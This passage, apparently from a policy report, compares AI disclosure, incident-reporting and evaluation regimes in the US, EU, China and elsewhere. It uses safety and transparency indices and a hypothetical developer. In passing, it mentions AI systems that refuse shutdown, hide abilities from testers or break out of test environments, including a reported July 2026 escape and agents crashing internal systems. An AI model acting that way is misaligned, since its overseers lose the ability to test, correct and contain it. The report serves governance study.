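Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which borrows many of its core duties from the other two laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. As in those laws, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model, and large developers must also publish their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the framework must cover how the company secures unreleased model weights. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties don't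 start until 2028, including outside audits, which neither of the other states required when Illinois passed the Act.

### The federal effort to displace state law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant State ones". A president cannot preempt state laws, meaning displace them with federal law, by instructing agencies. Congress has to pass a statute, or a court has to find that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

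The burden the order describes is real in principle, because a developer in California has customers in every state, but it is still small for frontier models. Three states have acted, and two of them copied much of the third's rules. A company that complies in California has already done most of what New York requires, apart from the filings and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Preemption without a federal replacement would also remove the only American statutes that require developers to publish safety frameworks. Some in the industry might accept that, since executives of leading AI companies met the president in late September 2026 and endorsed a vision of industry self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead proposed elements for a federal law, described them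 as a floor, and opposed broad preemption, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it finds the federal rule at least as strict. This would spare companies duplicate reports without leaving a period when they don't have to report incidents to anyone.

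### China

China's disclosure duties depend mainly on whether a service reaches the public and could influence opinion, not on size. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require such services to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require them to file before launch and undergo a security assessment. Regulators can also demand details of a model's training data, including its sources, scale and type. Almost all of this information is confidential. A public register shows which services have filed, but not what their developers told the regulator.

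The assessment mostly covers content. Its underlying standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breach of trade secrets and infringement of privacy. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. If Larkspur were Chinese, it would therefore give the CAC a detailed account of what its chatbot says about politics, but the assessment would not require it to report the hacking score of 48.

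Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content with both a sign that people can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's data. This duty does serve the public directly. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities much more. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, drafted the framework under the CAC's guidance, and this version appeared on 14 September 2026. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. The inherent risks include models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test environment into real systems. The preface warns that AI shows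 signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might move beyond human control.

The document also notes that developers of closed models design their safeguards alone, and that outsiders find these safeguards hard to audit. With open models, anyone can remove the safeguards, and no fix reaches every copy.

The framework is not binding yet, and PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes its contents as recommendations. They may still matter, because Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary in a South Korean news outlet, the framework informs national standards, which inform rules for each industry and then companies' own practice. The commentary also describes an appendix on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Each agent would have its own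 identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person would approve its riskiest actions.

China has begun to introduce binding rules on AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a May 2026 policy from the CAC and two other bodies names operational loss of control as a risk. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and a mandatory national standard on agent safety is in preparation. These measures concern the control of agents and don't yet require developers to tell anybody how dangerous a model is, which is the main thing the Californian and European laws are meant to make them disclose.

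### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is binding and carries modest fines. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Further duties apply in ten "high-impact" areas, such as health care, hiring and lending, so what the law requires depends largely on where people use AI. OhmyNews reported that companies had asked the government only about ten times whether a product counted as high-impact.

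The Korean Act also requires developers of the largest systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Under the government's decree, this duty applies only to systems that reach a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and pose a serious and widespread risk to life, safety or basic rights. A developer whose system reaches the threshold could therefore still argue that the duty does not apply.

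Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no fines. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance. A Japanese official can ask Larkspur about its hacking test, but Larkspur has no specific duty to run one, publish the result or report a break-in. This is weak accountability by Bovens's definition, because the government can ask questions but can impose little beyond embarrassment.

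The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so companies' duties come from older or broader laws. They must report a breach of personal data to the data-protection regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots. None of these laws requires a developer to publish a safety framework or disclose that its model can help with hacking. AISI learns about such capabilities by testing models, but it does so through agreements with the companies.

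### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Law or code | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
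| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Larger incidents on a company's own network | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| UK, data-protection law | Breach of personal data | 72 hours |

On these figures China is the strictest and California among the slowest. The comparison misleads, however, because the deadlines apply to different events.

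Suppose again that criminals use Larkspur's model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital cancels operations for a week, and nobody dies. If Larkspur has signed the EU's Code, it probably has to make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved, provided the disruption was serious enough. In California it does not have to report, because people directed the attack, so it was not a cyberattack without human oversight, and the damage was far below $1 billion. In China the hospital has to report within hours because the incident happened on its network, but this rule places no duty on Larkspur.

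An assessor should therefore check how a law defines an incident before looking at its reporting deadline. In November 2026 a panel convened by California's Governor Newsom recommended that companies report more kinds of incident, and that the deadline for critical ones fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wanted developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

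### Two companies under every law

Suppose that Larkspur trained its largest model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and had revenue of $2 billion last year. A younger company, Tansy, trained its largest model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue of $300 million in the same year. Both offer chatbots to the public in every country in the table.

| Law | Larkspur | Tansy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties, including those for systemic risk | The same |
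| California SB 53 | None | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | None | The lighter of two sets of duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (phased in from 2027) | None | Basic transparency report |
| China | Filing, security assessment and labels | The same |
| South Korea | Notices and labels | Notices and labels, plus risk management if the system meets the other conditions |
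| Japan | General duty to cooperate | The same |
| United Kingdom | No duty specific to AI | The same |

The EU treats the two companies alike because both trained their models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and its classification does not depend on revenue. China treats them alike because both offer their services to the public. In the three American states, neither company has to publish a safety framework or its assessments of catastrophic risk. Those requirements apply only when both the model and the company's revenue are large enough, and Larkspur falls short only on model size and Tansy only on revenue.

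The argument for the revenue test is that writing a framework and assessing catastrophic risks takes specialist staff, and a rule that only rich companies can afford to follow may protect them from competitors. But Tansy's model could be the more dangerous of the two, and the harm from an attack would not depend on the developer's revenue. A company that can pay for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training can presumably pay for a safety report. The exemption makes more sense for a university, or for a start-up that has adapted somebody else's model.

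### How the laws count training compute

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to ITHome's report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. If Anthropic's models are typical of the frontier, the American threshold excludes many of the frontier models the law was written for.

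Whether a model exceeds the computing threshold depends on which computing the law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores) or other material changes the developer makes. New York's definition also includes the original run. The EU counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, and the Act's preamble expressly includes computing used to generate synthetic data, or training material written by another model.

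Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a first training run, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data. The EU's method counts all three, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. In California, the company could argue that its total is only 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the state's threshold, because the statute does not mention synthetic data. If Kaplan's figure excludes synthetic data, some of Anthropic's models may have used more compute by the EU's method than the figure implies.

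Under SB 53, the computing used for each update counts toward the total of the model it builds on, so a model can start below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and an improved version can cross it months later.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. If Larkspur published its weights and another firm removed the safeguards, that firm would probably have none of these duties for the model, even though it had made the model more dangerous.

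SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic despite Kaplan's disclosure. "Most" suggests that at least one model passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company's revenue is well above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, and its definition of a critical safety incident also refers to frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a powerful model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 53 would not require it to publish a risk assessment of the model or report an accident involving it. A company whose models were all that size would have no duties under the law.

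The European threshold works better. A model trained with far less compute than 10²⁶ operations may still be several times over the EU's 10²⁵, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's only remedy is slower. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to ITHome, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's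 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

This criticism applies only partly to training compute, because the laws count reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect. But compute has the same deeper weakness. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

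Lowering the threshold risks covering too many companies. A draft federal bill that circulated in October 2026 would have set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The technology investor David Sacks, who attributed the draft to Anthropic, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, since computing gets cheaper and ordinary start-ups will one day train at that scale. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would already exempt most of the models Anthropic released this year.

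Kaplan would rather rely on several measures, including tests of what a finished model can do. Such tests measure the danger more directly, but a company gets the results only after training, and one that wants to avoid a duty has a reason to test poorly. A company can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check the estimate. The EU combines the two, with capability as the legal test and compute as a presumption that either side can challenge. This gives the AI Office more to argue about with companies and requires more judgement than a plain number would, but the EU's threshold is the only one of these that can cover a small, dangerous model without a change in the law.

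## What developers actually publish

The disclosure laws are too new to have produced much official data on what developers publish. The best measurements so far come from outsiders who score or count what the companies release.

### Grades for safety practices

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They used company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and the institute converted the grades to numbers (4 for an A, 0 for an F) and averaged them.

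| Company | Home country | Overall score | Grade for information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D | No |
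| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | D- | No |

The three companies ranked last, each with an overall F, are xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. Mistral's score is weak evidence about EU law, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

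The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Perhaps companies with good practices are more willing to describe them, or perhaps answering raises a score by giving the experts more to read. xAI answered for earlier editions but not for this one, and its grade fell from D to F, though it is hard to know how much of that drop came from not answering.

The institute cannot check what companies say about themselves and acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is therefore meaningless, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for one harsh grader to explain.

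In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), four of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition got a lower grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. The institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades without any change in what the companies did. But the index also noted some specific declines, such as the lack of a human uplift trial in Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment. This is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

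### Why the transparency scores fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about its flagship model, including its training data, the computing used, the tests it went through and how people use it. Because the index measures only disclosure, a company that is very open about a dangerous model can still score well.

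The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model trained on the questions will look more capable than it is.

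The average had been 58 a year earlier, and roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop, usually summarized as a collapse in transparency, comes from a change in which companies were scored. The 2024 average covered 14 companies, and only nine of them appear again in 2025. The four companies that the researchers scored for the first time did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average is about 49. The same nine companies averaged about 55 in the 2024 edition, so their average fell by about six points.

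The indicators changed too. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), says that the researchers added new topics and set stricter standards for several old ones. Harder indicators could account for some or all of the six remaining points. Finding out would require scoring the companies' 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

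Some evidence suggests that companies did become more secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies contacted by the researchers that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This drop matters because the 2024 reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

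The six-point average also hides large movements in both directions. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained a good deal, presumably because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

### Counting safety results in China

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, used a simpler method in October 2026. It listed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published safety results. According to The Indian Express, the companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The firm found a result for 31 of the 857 models (3.6%). Only nine of the 857 (1.1%) had a result available by launch day.

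These percentages depend heavily on the counting rules, which Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) sets out. The researchers searched model cards (short documents that describe a model), release notes and technical reports. They counted only a number or a substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements about testing, such as DeepSeek's that it carries out safety evaluations and attacks its own models to find weaknesses, did not count without a result.

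This rule is strict but fair, because readers can't do anything with an unsupported assurance. SemiAnalysis also did not apply one model's result to its other sizes and versions, and this rule affects the percentage more. If Larkspur released a model in eight sizes, each in a basic and a chat version, and published a thorough safety report on only the largest chat model, it would have one result for 16 releases, or 6%. A company that releases many small variants will look worse than one that releases a single large model, even if both test equally well. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety. The list included 116 research models alongside 741 meant for products and went back to 2021, when published safety results were rarer everywhere.

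The firm gave no figure for American companies, so 3.6% isn't enough to conclude that Chinese companies publish less. American companies also release small variants, which would lower their percentage under the same rules. Another of the firm's findings is much better for comparison because it doesn't depend on the number of variants. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public results on all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

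A model with no published test results may still have been tested. Chinese companies file security assessments with the regulator before launch, and state-linked bodies run tests as well. In July 2025 the research institute CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A hospital choosing between the 15 models would learn that most carry some risk, but not which ones.

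Part of the reason may be how the companies see safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety more as compliance than as a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude would have little reason to publish what the regulator already has.

The state can also end disclosures that a company has begun. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Colville also read the laboratories' technical papers and found some frank admissions, including that agents had crashed a company's internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment, as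 OpenAI's did in July 2026. That could mean it has not happened in China or that nobody has written about it.

### Why open weights are not a safety report

Many Chinese companies can answer the charge of secrecy by pointing out that they publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders test the models. This is an advantage over closed models, which outsiders can test only as far as the owners allow. For example, CAISI tested Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 and reported that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

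But weights are only a long list of numbers. They do not show which tests the developer ran, what the results were, or whether anyone inside the company objected to the release. If Larkspur had published its weights, the hospital's computer staff could have rerun the hacking test, given the skill and the machines, and might also have got 48. They still would not have learned that Larkspur's own testers had only four days, or that the company had decided in advance to release at any score under 50. Accountability requires the developer to explain its conduct, which publishing the weights does not do.

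Outsiders also can't start examining a model until its weights are out, which is too late to prevent the release. A safety report published at launch at least shows what the developer knew when it could still have withheld the model.

The transparency scores support the same conclusion. In Wan and colleagues' figures, the five companies with open flagship models averaged about 50, and the eight with closed ones about 35. That lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three open companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, which is below the average for the closed companies. Open weights may benefit the public in other ways, but they are a poor substitute for published test results.

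### How much the national averages can bear

The table below converts company scores from both indices into national ones, assigning each company to its owner's country.

| Home country | AI Safety Index: companies | Average (range) | Transparency Index: companies | Average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 1.78 (0.65 to 2.66) | 9 | 43 (14 to 95) |
| China | 3 | 0.74 (0.47 to 0.88) | 2 | 29 (26 to 32) |
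| France | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 18 |
| Israel | 0 | | 1 | 66 |

American companies score higher on average than Chinese companies on both the transparency index and the safety index. But the spread among American companies is several times the gap between the two countries' averages on transparency, and it is also larger than the gap on safety. A customer can therefore infer little about how much a developer publishes from the fact that it is American. xAI, for example, scores below both Chinese companies on the transparency index and below two of the three Chinese companies on the safety index.

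A single company can also change a national average substantially. If an assessor counted Google DeepMind as British, the United Kingdom would have the highest national average on the safety index, 2.01, and the American average would fall to 1.73. The British average would then reflect only one company, which an American firm owns. On the transparency index, leaving out IBM, which does not compete at the frontier, would cut the American lead over China from 14 points to about seven. The safety index includes DeepSeek only as an exception, because the company had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to assess. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese average would rise from 0.74 to 0.88.

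There aren't many more frontier developers to add to the sample, so instead of comparing averages, it seems better to count how many companies in each country have taken a specific step. All five American companies in the safety index have published a safety framework, while none of the three Chinese companies has. The experts told Mistral, too, to publish a full one. This comparison does not depend on weights or on which other companies are in the index, and it matches what Californian and Chinese law require. It does not prove that the Californian law caused the difference, since several of the American companies had frameworks years before it.

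### Whether the indices reward paperwork and Western habits

In any index built from documents, a company could improve its grade by writing a whistleblowing policy and then ignoring it. The transparency index states that it measures only documents. The safety index partly addresses the problem. Four of its indicators are benchmark results, which depend on how a model behaves, and its reviewers sometimes considered what companies did as well as what they wrote. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it. SemiAnalysis avoided the problem by counting only results.

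The complaint about Western formats is stronger. Ten of the safety index's 37 indicators concern information sharing. Five of these depend on whether a company has signed or answered something: the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul summit commitments, the G7's reporting scheme, the institute's own survey, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute organised that statement itself, so companies that disagree with its politics lose credit. A Chinese company that files everything its own regulator asks for gains little from any of the five. Six of the seven experts work in North America or Britain, and a researcher who reads mainly English will miss some of what a company publishes in Chinese.

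The institute has tried to correct for this. It gives the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each area, and one of the experts, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts have used the information. In the previous edition they praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reports, which give its companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western companies have, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

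A rough calculation shows how much the bias could matter. Each of the six areas counts for a sixth of the overall score. If the experts had given Z.ai the same B+ for information sharing as Anthropic, instead of a D, its overall score would have risen by about 0.4 to roughly 1.3, level with Meta and still well behind Google DeepMind. So the bias may be large enough to reorder the middle of the table, but it doesn't explain the gap between Z.ai and the top companies, or why a French company that has signed the EU's Code got the lowest score.

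More fundamentally, these indices measure what the public can find out, not what a regulator receives. Mistral may have sent the AI Office the full safety framework that the Code requires without publishing it. That would count in favour of European supervision, but it would not help the hospital.

An index also goes out of date quickly. In August 2026, ten weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described Z.ai's large investment in interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and its staged release of GLM-5.3. The company may well do better in the next edition.

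### What companies did with their voluntary promises

Before any of these laws, governments relied on voluntary commitments. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading companies to make eight, on subjects such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting weights. A zero doesn't necessarily mean weak security, since a company may guard its weights well without publishing how, but a commitment is of little use to the public if nobody can check it.

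At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Mistral and Zhipu committed to publishing safety frameworks by February 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish one. Neither company faced consequences, as one would expect when no body is responsible for holding companies to their commitment.

The G7 countries set up a reporting scheme under the Hiroshima process, in which companies describe how they manage risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared the reports in September 2025. Companies are reporting on themselves, so the scheme improves disclosure but adds no verification.

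A handful of people do much of the work of tracking such promises. The research group SaferAI updated its ratings of safety frameworks in July 2026. Two other trackers that the institute recommends, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, are both projects of Zach Stein-Perlman, and neither had been updated since September 2025 when the institute published its index.

### The weakening of pledges to pause

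The most important promise in a safety framework is what the company will do if a model is too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to stop on their own if they came close to certain limits. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that all four had weakened or dropped these pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Stuart Russell, one of the experts, went further and told the institute that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

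The argument for a conditional pledge has some merit. If Larkspur stops and Tansy carries on, the dangerous model still arrives a few months later, from a company that may care less about safety. Larkspur also loses the income that pays for its safety research.

Suppose both companies promise to delay any model that scores 50 on the hacking test, unless a rival is about to release something similar. If both reach 50 in the same month, each can point to the other and release its model without breaking its promise. The promises therefore don't guarantee a delay in a close race, when a pause would matter most.

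In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. A joint pause would solve Larkspur's problem in principle. But the companies would stop only if several well-funded developers in both the United States and China stopped at the same time, on identical terms that everyone could verify. They have not said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

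The new laws do little to stop the retreat, and may even encourage it. SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a firm promise to pause creates a legal risk that a vague one does not. A company can still lawfully weaken its promise if it publishes and explains the change, and this would not appear as a loss of transparency in any of the disclosure counts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks while the experts were complaining that standards kept changing. Several of those frameworks do not make clear who inside the company has the authority to stop a release.

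## Who checks the developers' claims

Readers have to take developers' word for almost everything they publish about safety. When Larkspur reports that its model scored 48 on the hacking test, the hospital cannot tell whether the figure is right or whether the testers tried hard. An outside evaluator has to check, and needs five things to do so properly.

An evaluator needs access to the model, preferably before release and with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to. The evaluator also needs skill, since a clumsy tester will underestimate what a model can do, and independence from the company and anyone else who would gain from a particular result. Without the freedom to publish, users such as hospitals may never learn what the evaluator found. Finally, the evaluator needs the power to compel testing, because voluntary arrangements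 are most likely to fail when a developer expects its model to do badly.

In the scores below, 2 means an evaluator clearly has what it needs, 1 means it has this partly or only on paper, and 0 means it lacks this.

### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent institute. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards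 or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. This access is close to the best possible, but it depends on the companies continuing to offer it.

The public has seen little of the results. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, the results CAISI has published for named models have mostly concerned Chinese ones. This is because, under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to assess both American and foreign systems, but the order to publish covers frontier models from China, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains.

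By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring more money. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. According to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026), the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

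The UK's AISI has far more money but no more legal power. No statute requires a company to give it a model or answer its questions. If Larkspur refused it access, AISI could still test the public version, but only after release and with the safeguards on.

UK AISI publishes more than CAISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools test results to show the best performance so far in each field. In 2023 models could do hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that normally require ten years' experience. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Parliament can use these figures to see how fast the danger is growing, but a hospital can't use them to work out which model to worry about.

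### The European Union's power to demand a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents leave doubt, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

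A Scientific Panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers, advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. If Larkspur's model had helped criminals attack hospitals in several countries, the Panel could alert the AI Office, and the Office could rerun the hacking test itself. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too little time to show that it has the staff to use them well.

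Developers' duties to involve outsiders are weaker. The Act lets a company evaluate its models internally, but the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. A company can forgo outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find adequate experts. Industry objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

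The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor update, although the company is the first to judge what counts as similar. The exception for a shortage of experts is harder to defend, because a company that offers evaluators five days and a poor contract will have trouble finding any. The AI Office would then have to recognize that the terms were the reason.

### Assessment before launch in China

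China's regulator, the CAC, has a power that CAISI and AISI lack, because a chatbot cannot lawfully open to the Chinese public until it has been through the security assessment. The developer normally does the assessment itself or pays someone else to do it. The CAC then reviews the file and can put its own questions to the model. This process does verify developers' claims, but mostly those about content. Frontier AI regulation in China does not require regular red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government, according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan that ChinAI summarised.

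State-linked institutes come closer to testing for dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 several of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to bodies like AISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. The members that test models include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. They check for outputs ranging from answers that harm the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

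CAICT's scheme works much like product certification. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them and issues certificates. It rated two of the 15 models in its July 2025 batch as high risk, which suggests that the scheme is more than a formality. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and agents to its benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. In early tests, agents that run on people's own devices produced little harmful text, but many struggled to refuse malicious tasks. Because CAICT usually withholds the models' names, companies face little public pressure to improve.

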